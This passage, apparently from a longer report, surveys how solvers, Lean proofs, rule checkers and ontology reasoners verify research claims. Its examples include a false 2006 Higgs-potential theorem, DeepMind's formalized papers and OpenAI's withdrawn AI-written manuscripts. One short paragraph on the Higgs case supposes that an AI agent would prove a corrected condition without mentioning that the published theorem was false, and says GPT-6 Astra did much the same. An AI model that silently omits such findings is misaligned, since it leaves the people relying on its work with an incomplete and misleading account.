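Solvers are complicated programs, and a bug can produce a wrong answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by substituting its values into the statements, but it is harder to check an answer that no counterexample exists, because there is nothing to substitute. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) accepts such an answer only with a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a small separate program can check. In this system, a language model writes an outline of a proof, and a small trusted program expands it into statements that need proof. If one fails, the model rewrites only that part of the outline. ProofSketcher proved 44.6% of the theorems in ProofNet, a set of mathematical statements with Lean versions, compared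 with 37.1% for the best rival tested. The program that translates each statement for the solver still has to preserve its meaning, and Kommuru and colleagues call this translation a common source of subtle errors.

Proof assistants also separate finding a proof from checking it. Lean has a small core, the kernel, that checks every step against the rules of its logic. The proof can come from a person, a language model or a search program. For example, Lean's June slides (2026) describe grind, an automatic prover modelled on SMT solvers, which produces ordinary proofs for the kernel to check. A bug in grind may stop it from finding a proof, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof that grind produces.

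According to Lean's reference manual, when Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A command lists the axioms that a proof uses, and a proof in mathematics normally needs at most three standard ones. In a proof about the heat-pump trial, the assumption that every household offered the subsidy fitted a heat pump would appear as an extra axiom or as a condition in the theorem, and Lean cannot check whether it is true.

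The manual places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, because either may exploit a flaw in the system. In July 2026, Lean fixed two kernel bugs that could let a malicious program prove any statement. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean release notes, July 22, 2026). The other worked even against comparator, Lean's strictest checking tool (Lean release notes, July 28, 2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have that bug, but it had a different one that an attacker could have exploited in the same proof.

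In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to mark a nonsensical proof as correct by exploiting a text-handling function outside the kernel (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) is using Lean to verify parts of its own checker, and this work has exposed another soundness bug. Independent checkers and repeated testing reduce the risk. An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident, so a false premise is the more likely problem in a research text.

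### Contradictory premises prove anything

Suppose a checker takes the earlier claim about fifteen households with an offer and fifteen without, and adds it to premises that already include the total of 28. The premises now imply that 30 = 28, and a proof can continue as follows:

1. Since 30 = 28, the statement "30 = 28 or the subsidy raised comfort" is true.
2. By arithmetic, 30 is not equal to 28.
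3. Therefore, the subsidy raised comfort.

Every step is valid. The same steps also prove that the subsidy lowered comfort, and Lean would accept both proofs. A solver would have the same problem. The premises cannot all be true together, so it would find no case in which they are true and the conclusion is false.

A checker should look for a case that satisfies the premises alone before it reports that anything follows from them. It should also keep the draft's claims separate from the model's premises until it has tested the claims.

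Contradictions can go unnoticed even in carefully written premises. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), on Kurt Gödel's logical argument for the existence of God, cites a paper by Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo on an inconsistency in that argument, whose discovery they call a success for AI. Kim and colleagues examined problems for which a model had proved a conclusion both true and false. In FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems, an AI judge traced seven such cases to contradictory premises in the problem itself. Models can also introduce contradictions. GPT-5 added an axiom during the proof stage in 105 cases, and in 12 of them the addition made the axioms inconsistent.

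### A person approves the assumptions

A Lean proof derives consequences from assumptions, while a scientist usually starts with observations and looks for a theory that would predict them. Medvedev and colleagues point out that no amount of data can formally prove such a theory. A proof becomes possible once the scientist adds assumptions, such as a probability model for the data.

Their system uses an AI agent to propose those assumptions. The agent receives a question in ordinary language and writes a mathematical model, separating the information it was given from what it added. It can search the literature or ask for more data. It then writes a Lean proof of its answer and revises it until Lean accepts it. A program extracts the assumptions and conclusions, and a scientist reads them as Lean code without having to read the steps in between. If the scientist rejects any, the agent tries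 again.

Medvedev and colleagues gave four tasks to two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Working separately, the agents had to predict the colour of the next ball from a box, estimate the fish population of a lake from simulated surveys, decide when to salt water so that it boils soonest, and predict how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. The table gives the number of passes through Lean and through human review, and the number of lines the reviewer had to read.

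| Task | Agent | Lean passes | Human passes | Lines for human review | Lines in full proof |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balls | Claude | 8 | 2 | 23 | 363 |
| Balls | GPT | 6 | 2 | 24 | 289 |
| Fish | Claude | 43 | 6 | 97 | 428 |
| Fish | GPT | 2 | 2 | 39 | 207 |
| Salt | Claude | 27 | 5 | 41 | 329 |
| Salt | GPT | 14 | 5 | 27 | 273 |
| Coffee | Claude | 16 | 1 | 25 | 115 |
| Coffee | GPT | 14 | 4 | 16 | 273 |

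Across the eight runs, the reviewer had to check 292 of 2,277 lines, or about 13%. The true saving in effort was probably smaller than this suggests, because seven of the runs needed more than one round of review. The lines left to check are also the ones that require scientific judgement.

The coffee task shows why. Both agents assumed a room at 20 °C, so the coffee cools from 70 degrees above room temperature to 40 degrees above it. Under the usual law of cooling, the time is:

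t = (C / G) × ln(70 / 40)

Here C is the heat needed to warm the coffee (and perhaps the cup) by one degree, and G is the rate of heat loss per degree of difference from the room. Lean can check the derivation of this formula, but G depends on the assumed cup and on how easily heat escapes from it. Halving G doubles the cooling time, and the proof stays valid. Claude assumed that the cup stored no heat and calculated about 22 minutes. GPT included the cup and got 30 to 32 minutes. The task let each agent choose its own cup, so the answers don't conflict.

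The fish estimates are harder to reconcile. Claude's main estimate was between 5,870 and 5,880 fish, but it got about 2,830 or about 17,000 under different assumptions about how easily fish are detected. GPT estimated about 3,388, with a range of 2,554 to 4,399, and calculated those figures outside the Lean proof. The agents had asked for different surveys and used different models. Medvedev and colleagues count both answers as correct, which is reasonable if "correct" means that each follows from its assumptions, but a fisheries manager would still need to know which one to use.

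All eight runs ended with a proof that Lean and the reviewer accepted, but the four tasks were toy problems and show only that the procedure is feasible. Medvedev and colleagues did not plant bad assumptions to see whether the reviewer would reject them. They also expect scientists who use such a system to be fluent in Lean or a similar language, and few scientists are now.

### One box of balls, three valid answers

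In the earlier ball task, someone has drawn ten balls from a box of 50 without putting them back, and all ten were black. Across similar boxes, the black fraction has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With a beta prior, the probability that the next ball is black depends on what the 0.1 describes.

The distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and after ten black balls the probability that the next is black is:

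(a + 10) / (a + b + 10)

Suppose the standard deviation describes an unlimited population, such as the output of the process that fills the boxes. The variance of a beta distribution with mean *m* is *m*(1 − *m*) / (*a* + *b* + 1). Here *m*(1 − *m*) is 0.1875 and the variance is 0.1² = 0.01, so *a* + *b* = 17.75. That gives *a* = 13.3125 and *b* = 4.4375, and the probability is 23.3125 / 27.75, or about 0.840.

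Now suppose that 0.1 describes the finished boxes. With only 50 balls in each, chance makes some boxes blacker than others even when the same process filled them. The variance of the black fraction in a box of *N* balls is:

[m(1 − m) / N] × [1 + (N − 1) / (a + b + 1)]

With *N* = 50 and a variance of 0.01, *a* + *b* = 28.4, so *a* = 21.3 and *b* = 7.1. The same formula gives a probability of 31.3 / 38.4, or about 0.815, that the next ball is black. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial prior. This prior gives a lower probability because chance accounts for part of the variation between boxes. The process itself varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, so ten black balls are weaker evidence that this box came from an unusually black batch.

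Both agents chose the beta-binomial prior and answered 313/384, which is 0.815. The question gives the mean and standard deviation "across these boxes", so this was the better reading. But the mean and standard deviation don't require a beta distribution. If each box instead started with 30, 40 or 45 black balls, in the proportions 7:15:2, the mean would still be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.1, but the probability that the next ball is black would be about 0.789.

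All three answers are valid, so the scientist can't use Lean to choose between them. The agents' agreement isn't enough to decide either, since both may have chosen the beta family as the textbook option. To decide between the priors, the scientist needs to know how the boxes were filled or see the counts from other boxes.

### Tying premises to recorded facts

Some premises are facts in a data file that a program can look up. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system in which Lean can mark a claim as verified only if the proof uses the recorded result of a query to a table. A language model chooses the queries and writes the proof, but it can't add facts of its own. If no proof succeeds, the system abstains.

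A query can establish that a table cell contains "alabama". To conclude from this that "Alabama has the highest HIV incidence rate", the proof needs a rule about what the rows and columns mean. Ren calls such a rule a lift. Once someone has audited the lifts for a table, proofs of all later claims about that table can use them. A wrong lift or a wrong number in the table can lead the system to verify a false claim.

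Ren tested the system on 120 unambiguous questions about tables. Given the correct formal statements, it answered all 120 correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no proof answered 114 correctly. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the formal statements itself, the system answered 101 correctly. Of the 19 failures, four came from mistranslations, eight were cases where the system abstained or gave up, and seven involved ambiguous questions or errors in the benchmark's own answers. With Claude Opus as the translator, 105 answers were correct and two failures came from mistranslations. A language-model pipeline had selected the questions and prepared the lifts, so tables from an ordinary research project would probably be harder.

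Ren also changed some tables to conflict with general knowledge, for example by lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa. In 20 tests with small changes like this, Sonnet followed the table 18 times with ordinary tools and all 20 times with the proof requirement. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, followed the table in all 20 even without the proof requirement. The requirement therefore gave only a small advantage on these tests, but it guards against a model reporting a number from general knowledge instead of the one in the file.

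### Checking only some of the steps

If a whole argument is translated into formulas at once, one bad formula can make the entire translation unusable. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) checks each step separately. A language model breaks its argument into steps, lists the statements that support each one, and answers "true", "false" or "uncertain". A theorem prover keeps the steps that follow from their listed support. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation from those steps and the original premises.

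Across five models, this method averaged 88.4% on FOLIO, compared with 77.5% for translating the whole problem. On ProverQA, which has longer arguments, the averages were 78.8% and 71.5%. The two methods performed about equally on ProofWriter, where translating the whole problem usually works. Across all the tests, the prover corrected 326 "uncertain" answers and made 19 correct ones wrong.

In pure logic, adding consequences of the premises can't make anything new provable, so the gain must come from a shorter search or from intermediate steps whose translation fills gaps in the original translation. Filling gaps this way may help, but it can also introduce a mistake. The method is also less useful for finding errors than its accuracy suggests. The prover never overturns a "true" or "false" answer, and Canoğlu and Qara don't count an unproved step against the model, because the translation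 may be wrong.

Many steps in a research paper are not deductions. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language for scientific claims that distinguishes strict inferences from presumptive ones. A presumptive inference comes with critical questions, which the author must answer or mark as open. For "so the subsidy raised comfort", one question might be whether the homes offered the subsidy were already warmer. A fixed policy sets the permitted kinds of inference, so a model can't invent a convenient one while writing. Ren's system also allows weaker grades of evidence, and a conclusion can never have a higher grade than its weakest premise.

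Another approach is to choose the check according to the type of claim. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, did this for reports on damaged medical devices. Exact rules compare dates, numbers and identifiers with the source. They accept 03.11.2024 as a match for 2024-11-03 but flag BF-1HTJO when the source has BF-1HTJ0, ending in a zero. For free text, the system measures how similar each statement is to the source material. The system detected over 83% of fabricated structured details and 72% of fabrications in free text. A similarity score is much weaker evidence than an exact match, since "the casing was cracked" and "the casing was not cracked" share most of their words.

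Experts can write down the rules of a field and have a program apply them to everything a model produces. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a Singapore railway regulation: a person on railway premises does not chew gum. A language model reads a story and extracts the facts that Alex is on a train and is chewing gum. The rule implies that Alex is not chewing gum, so the program reports a conflict. The story leaves open whether another passenger is chewing anything, so the program can send the model a follow-up question and compare the answer with what the rule implies.

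The program can also introduce a new case to test a rule. When a model compares 15.2 with 15.12, the program multiplies both numbers by 10, has the model compare the products, and checks that the two answers agree. In tests with models from 2025, this system, RvLLM, detected nearly all the errors in 100 number comparisons and 52.2% of wrong solutions to algebraic inequalities, for which its rules were incomplete. On the railway regulations, adding RvLLM raised the detection rate by between 15.7% and 50.2%, depending on the model.

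Experts need time to write the rules, but the rules are short and reusable. A solver can use them to find a household that a draft places both inside and outside the trial. It would not find the error in sentence 2, because no rule requires households without a subsidy to buy a heat pump or forbids them from buying one. The error is in the word "so", and finding it requires testing the inference.

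## What formalizing whole papers has found

A research paper contains dozens of linked claims, and formalizing all of them takes far more work than testing one inference. The few careful attempts so far have found errors that readers had missed, including one in a physics theorem that had stood for twenty years.

### A false theorem about two Higgs fields

The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a field whose value at each point in space and time is a pair of complex numbers. A popular extension, the two-Higgs-doublet model, has two, Φ₁ and Φ₂. In 2006, Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a test for whether this model's potential, a formula for the energy of the fields, is stable. A potential is stable if the energy never falls below some fixed number *c*, whatever values the fields take.

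In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add this standard result to Physlib, a Lean library for physics. Tooby-Smith chose a 2006 paper on the topic because it looked easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error.

The paper's argument separates the overall size of the fields from everything else about them. Let K₀ be the sum of their squared lengths, and let **k** be a list of three numbers (k₁, k₂, k₃), with length at most 1, that describes how the two fields compare. When K₀ is above zero, the potential is:

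V = K₀ J₂(**k**) + K₀² J₄(**k**)

The model's parameters determine the functions J₂ and J₄. For large K₀ the second term dominates, so J₄ must not be negative anywhere. Where J₄ is zero, only the first term is left, so J₂ must not be negative there. Tooby-Smith calls this condition C:

For every **k**, either J₄(**k**) > 0, or J₄(**k**) = 0 and J₂(**k**) ≥ 0.

The 2006 paper treats condition C as equivalent to stability, and its Theorem 1 reworks that claim. Every stable potential does satisfy condition C, but some potentials that satisfy condition C are not stable.

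For any single **k**, condition C guarantees a lowest energy. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the minimum is at K₀ = −J₂ / (2J₄), where V = −J₂² / (4J₄). But that minimum depends on **k**, and stability requires a single lower bound that holds for every **k**. If the minima fall without limit as **k** varies, the potential has no lower bound.

Tooby-Smith found such a potential, with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0 because **k** has length at most 1. So J₂ is zero too, and condition C holds. As **k** approaches that point along the unit circle, with k₂ negative and k₃ = 0, the minimum keeps falling. At k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = −0.6, it is −0.36 / (4 × 0.04) = −2.25. It falls to −24.75 at k₁ = 0.98 and to about −2,500 at k₁ = 0.9998. Lean has checked that this potential satisfies condition C and is unstable.

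In ordinary prose, "the energy is bounded below for every **k**" can mean either that one lower bound holds for all **k** or that each **k** has its own. The definition of stability in Lean has to introduce the bound *c* either before or after "for all fields", and a proof then has to supply the kind of bound the definition requires.

The correct condition keeps *c*. A potential is stable if and only if there is a number *c* ≥ 0 such that, for every **k**, J₄ ≥ 0 and, wherever J₂ is negative, J₂² ≤ 4*c*J₄. This is harder to apply than condition C because it requires finding *c*. Whether a simpler test exists is an open question.

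The error probably does little practical damage. It affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists test only the K₀² term, for which the 2006 conclusions still hold. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalization. Because the paper was among the first that anyone tried to formalize, he worries that there are many more. His worry is reasonable, but one paper is too few to estimate an error rate.

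The case also provides little evidence about AI translators, because Tooby-Smith did not use AI extensively. An AI agent told to formalize a stability theorem in Lean might have proved the correct condition without mentioning that the published one was false. GPT-6 Astra did much the same with the wrongly factored cubic in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

### When a proof will not close

Formalization can also show that a proof is incomplete without showing that its conclusion is false. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes what happened after he submitted a paper claiming to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A magic square is a grid in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A reviewer rejected the paper without looking for an error, reasoning that such proofs almost always contain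 one, and advised him to formalize the proof in Lean using AI coding agents.

He did, and Lean accepted large parts of the argument, but one general step failed. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, and then assumed that their values could never be square numbers, which does not follow. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

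Fukui found this gap himself, without Lean flagging it. To finish the formalization, he had to write the missing claim down as a hypothesis, and he then saw that his sixty pages contained no proof of it. He now has a checked proof that no such magic square exists if the hypothesis is true. A checker should report the original theorem as unresolved rather than false, since nobody has found a counterexample.

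Some authors now publish their proofs in this conditional form from the start. AI agents found and drafted the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) and translated them into Lean. The formalization covers every step of the paper's own proofs. Most of the results cited from other papers have no Lean proof, so theorems that depend on them include them as hypotheses. An accompanying file lists where the formal statements differ in form from the text, and the human author checked the main definitions and statements. Readers can therefore see which proofs were checked in Lean and which results are assumed.

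### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

Most authors will not formalize their own papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, released in December 2026, is an attempt to do it for them. AI systems translate the definitions, theorems and proofs of mathematics and computer science papers into Lean, and a website shows the original statements next to the formal ones. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*, the models include Gemini 4. An outside group, Vibe Math Lab, counted 27,939 papers on December 5, ranging from works written before 1500 to research from 2026.

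Lean has checked every formalization, and none uses "sorry", the keyword that marks an unfinished proof. But a paper usually relies on earlier theorems, and many of these have no formal proof yet. The project calls these results megatheorems. It adds them as axioms and records which ones each paper uses. If the heat-pump paper were formalized the same way, sentence 8, "Earlier trials found the same", could be added as an axiom. Lean would then accept whatever followed from it, even though nobody had read the earlier trials.

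An axiom is riskier than a hypothesis. A false hypothesis makes one theorem worthless, and it is visible in that theorem's statement. An axiom in a shared library is available to every proof that imports the library, so one badly worded megatheorem could undermine many papers. The records of axioms make it possible to trace which papers are affected.

Google DeepMind warns that the wording of the megatheorems, the faithfulness of the translations and the accompanying remarks "require human verification". This verification matters most when a formalization appears to refute a published claim. According to Radar Digital, the project advises against treating a discrepancy as an error in the original paper, because the discrepancy may come from an unstated assumption, a mathematical convention or a mistranslation. A convention caused the Lean version of the textbook statement about matrices to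 be false.

Small error rates add up over a whole paper. If a paper has ten statements and each independently has a 95% chance of being translated faithfully, the chance that all ten are faithful is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At that rate, about 11,000 of the 27,939 papers would contain at least one mistranslation. The true rate is unknown, but Meek and colleagues found much higher rates of mismatch in other large projects, so a 5% error rate is not a pessimistic assumption.

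### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he expected more errors to turn up.

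Most of the manuscripts had no Lean proofs, though sources differ on how many did. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count 162. Voss (2026), in *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error*, counts 300 of the 719 left after the withdrawals, or about 42%. OpenAI warned in its description of the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

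The three withdrawn manuscripts probably did not have Lean proofs, at least for the broken steps, because Lean should reject a sign error that invalidates an argument. This is an inference from how Lean works, not from OpenAI's records. If it is right, the withdrawals are evidence about the reliability of unchecked AI proofs, not checked ones. If the manuscripts did have Lean proofs, the formal versions must have differed from the prose, which would be a more serious problem.

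The withdrawals also show how errors spread when one AI system writes many related papers. Two of the three manuscripts had inherited their mistake from the third, so their agreement did not provide three independent pieces of evidence.

### Looking for counterexamples instead

It is often cheaper to look for a mistake than to prove that there isn't one. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large search of this kind in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review, and look for explicit counterexamples. They sorted the papers by the severity of what it found:

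| Result | 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row represents 39 papers in the earlier group and 2 in the later one. If the rate of major errors had stayed at 5.95%, a sample of 137 papers would contain two or fewer with major errors about 1% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of papers with any counterexample also fell, from 64% to 39%, a comparison based on far more papers.

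Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. He also suggests that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an AI-generated argument, in which case the errors are still there and GPT-6.1 Sol misses them. Even if authors did fix errors beforehand, the drop probably overstates how much the papers improved, because checking drafts with similar models mostly removes the errors that such models can find. The mix of subjects may also have changed between the two groups.

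Gehrunger writes that each counterexample "was then verified", but doesn't specify whether a person, a program or another model checked them. Any reader who knows the subject can check a counterexample directly, so this omission matters less than it would for most AI findings. Who did the checking is more important for the severity ratings, which require judgement about what an author meant.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to examine a few dozen published papers in his field. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed by hand that all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, where the proof of a theorem described certain functions incorrectly, although the theorem still seems to be true. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, but the published paper had not been corrected.

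He points out that a specific objection, such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2", takes minutes to check, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But a report that lists no errors doesn't certify that a paper is correct. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, and the MathArena search that Gehrunger describes can't establish how many it missed in the 317 papers where it found none.

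### Does a proof need readers?

The OpenAI release revived a debate that the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis began in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, criticizing it, teaching it and using it in other work. They thought formal verifications of computer programs were too long and tedious for anyone to read, and so could not earn trust this way. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends a careful reading of their argument, on which mechanical checking may work perfectly well but isn't what makes mathematics trustworthy.

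DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to AI-written proofs and make three objections. The first is that a perfect proof is useless if the specification, the formal statement being proved, is wrong. Their example is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides. It works for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame, and 4 for a cube with a cubical hollow inside it. Euler had no precise definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to work one out.

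This is a good objection, and the experiments on translation support it, but it has less force when experts settle the formal statement in advance. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. It proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. Fukui recounts that mathematicians had examined that version years earlier and noticed that it depended on the arbitrary value Lean gives the zeta function at *s* = 1, where the function is undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

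Few papers get this treatment. In an ordinary paper, the author chooses the definitions and the theorem together, and nobody has examined either beforehand. A machine can't do all of this examination, because before it can check that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone has to formalize the question, and that formalization needs the same check. *Verification abundance* calls this the grounding regress, and it ends only when a person judges that a formal object means what they had in mind.

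DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that to believe a Lean proof, a reader has to trust Lean's kernel, then the compiler that built it, then the operating system underneath. They cite this year's soundness bugs, which are real, and OpenAI's withdrawal of papers, which is weak evidence about Lean unless those papers had Lean proofs. But according to Fukui, several independent checkers accepted the Riemann proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

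Human refereeing is also fallible. Fukui recalls that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and reportedly ended up "99% certain". Hales and his colleagues finished a formal proof in 2014. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, found errors in his own published work that had gone unnoticed for years because nobody had checked a trusted author's technical arguments in detail. For a very long proof, a small proof-checking program that anyone can rerun is a better basis for trust than a tired referee, though it doesn't give absolute certainty.

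The third objection is about usefulness. DeMillo and Lipton argue that an unreadable proof shows only whether a result is verified, and teaches nobody anything. Benjamin Friedman makes a milder version of this point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument and convinced himself.

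The Riemann proof partly supports DeMillo and Lipton's view. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it, and Fukui describes the missing explanation as an "understanding debt". But knowing that the theorem was true helped other people, who within five days produced a version about 150 times shorter and began writing guides for human readers. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal checking of truly interesting theorems would "never result in a clean bill of health". That prediction seems to have been wrong, since the Riemann hypothesis is surely an interesting theorem.

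When a check fails, the author can learn much more than that it failed. Tooby-Smith found a counterexample and a corrected condition, and Fukui identified the exact claim he still had to prove.

Fukui divides a referee's job into five parts: deciding whether the argument is correct, whether the paper proves what it claims to, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. He thinks a proof checker does the first and part of the second. DeMillo and Lipton are mainly concerned with whether the result matters and whether others can understand it, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. DeMillo and Lipton want AI companies to present one important result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. A company could do that and also supply a Lean proof.

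AI can produce papers far faster than people can read them, and DeMillo and Lipton's strongest point is that an author has to show why a result deserves a reader's time. Checks that authors run before they publish would help with this. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission, so that referees can start with specific objections. With a Lean proof, referees don't have to search line by line for gaps and can spend the time on the definitions and on whether the result is interesting.

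## Ontologies

Sentence 3 of the draft reads, "Heat pumps, like other combustion heaters, use less fuel in mild weather." The trial's pumps ran on electricity rather than burning fuel, so "like other combustion heaters" puts them in the wrong category. A checker can catch this error only if its ontology covers heating equipment.

### Classes, relations and rules

An ontology has classes, such as heat pumps and households, and relations, such as "heats", which links a pump to a household. *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an ontology's general rules, such as "every heat pump is a heater", from its facts about individuals, such as "the device in house 1 is a heat pump". Many ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which is based on a family of logics simple enough that a program called a reasoner can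 usually determine whether a set of statements is consistent.

Two kinds of rule matter most for sentence 3. A subclass rule puts every member of one class into another, as "every heat pump is a heater" does. A disjointness rule prevents two classes from sharing any members. For example, the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example, makes meat toppings disjoint from vegetable toppings, so nothing can be both. *Beyond Statistical Parroting* (Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, 2025) used this ontology in an experiment.

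### How a reasoner finds a contradiction

The aside in sentence 3 amounts to a subclass rule. A checker adds it to the ontology and the trial records, which gives the reasoner three relevant statements:

1. No heat pump is a combustion heater (ontology).
2. The device in house 1 is a heat pump (trial record).
3. Every heat pump is a combustion heater (draft).

Statements 2 and 3 imply that the device is a combustion heater, while statements 1 and 2 imply that it isn't. The draft therefore contradicts the model.

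The trial record is essential because, without it, the other two statements can both be true if no heat pumps exist. A reasoner would then classify the ontology as consistent, even though its class of heat pumps can never have a member. A checker should report such impossible classes as well as contradictions.

If the ontology has no disjointness rule, sentence 3 passes. The reasoner does not use the meanings of the words "heat pump" and "combustion", and would work the same way if the classes were named C1 and C2. The verdict should then be "unresolved", because no rule could have excluded the claim. But the reasoner reports only that it found no contradiction, which is easy to mistake for approval. Fathallah, Das and colleagues, in *From GPT to Mistral*, use a scanner called OOPS! that looks for common flaws in ontologies, including missing disjointness rules.

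### When the rule is wrong

Some heat pumps burn fuel. The US Department of Energy's *Absorption Heat Pumps* describes a type that runs on a heat source, often natural gas, instead of electricity. The heat boils ammonia out of water. The ammonia releases heat as it condenses, absorbs heat as it evaporates, and then dissolves in the water again.

Suppose the draft also contained the sentence "The office next door has a gas-fired heat pump, which burns natural gas." It could easily be true, but the checker would flag it because the ontology's rule is too strong and covers all heat pumps. An expert could replace the rule with "no electric heat pump is a combustion heater" and record that the trial's pumps are electric. The sentence about the office would then pass, but sentence 3 would still fail because it implies that the electric heat pump in house 1 is a combustion heater, which the new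 rule forbids.

A reasoner can find a minimal set of conflicting statements, but it can't determine which of them is false. Monti and colleagues propose turning such a set into an objection for the language model that wrote the text. This works well if the ontology is right, but if the ontology wrongly rules out gas-fired heat pumps, the model may delete a true sentence about one. A person who sees the rule next to the sentence may notice that the rule is wrong.

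### Missing facts

Suppose the trial's installation register lists heat pumps in 13 homes and has no entry for house 20, but the draft states that one was fitted there. An OWL reasoner makes the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, so it finds no contradiction. A checker that made the closed-world assumption, as many databases do, would treat the missing fact as false and flag the sentence.

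The right choice depends on how people kept the register. If the installer had to register every pump to get paid, a missing entry is good evidence that there was no pump. If registration was voluntary, flagging the sentence may raise a false alarm. A checker can also combine the two assumptions, for example by treating the list of households as complete and the list of heater types as open, since manufacturers keep inventing new types.

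The assumption also affects counts. "Only 13 homes fitted a heat pump" follows from the register only if the register is assumed to be complete, since an incomplete one could omit a fourteenth. OWL reasoners also don't assume that different names refer to different things. If the ontology allows each house at most one heat pump and the draft mentions pump A and pump B in house 3, the reasoner concludes that A and B are the same pump. It reports a contradiction only if another statement establishes that they are different.

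Treating missing facts as false can itself create contradictions. Suppose a field note records that house 5 "fitted a heat pump or kept its boiler", without specifying which. Neither fact appears separately, so a simple closed-world checker treats both as false, which contradicts the note. Adding facts can also remove a contradiction, as when the one reported for house 20 disappears once someone adds its pump to the register. When missing facts count as unknown, adding facts can create contradictions but never remove them.

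### Checking generated text

Monti and colleagues propose a loop like the one for Sudoku in the first section, with a reasoner as the verifier. The system adds the language model's translated answer to the ontology, the reasoner tests whether the result is consistent, and the system sends the model an English description of any conflict. The prompt can include an instruction to give short answers that use only concepts with a direct counterpart in the ontology. Research prose is seldom this restricted, and every sentence that needs a concept the ontology lacks lowers the checker's coverage.

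The proposal included no experiment. Babaei Giglou and colleagues mention a 2025 pipeline by Vsevolodovna and Monti that uses OWL ontologies and reasoners in a similar loop. Vsevolodovna and Monti were concerned that language models would not understand logical objections, especially those containing a negation. Models that can write Lean proofs are much less likely to have that problem.

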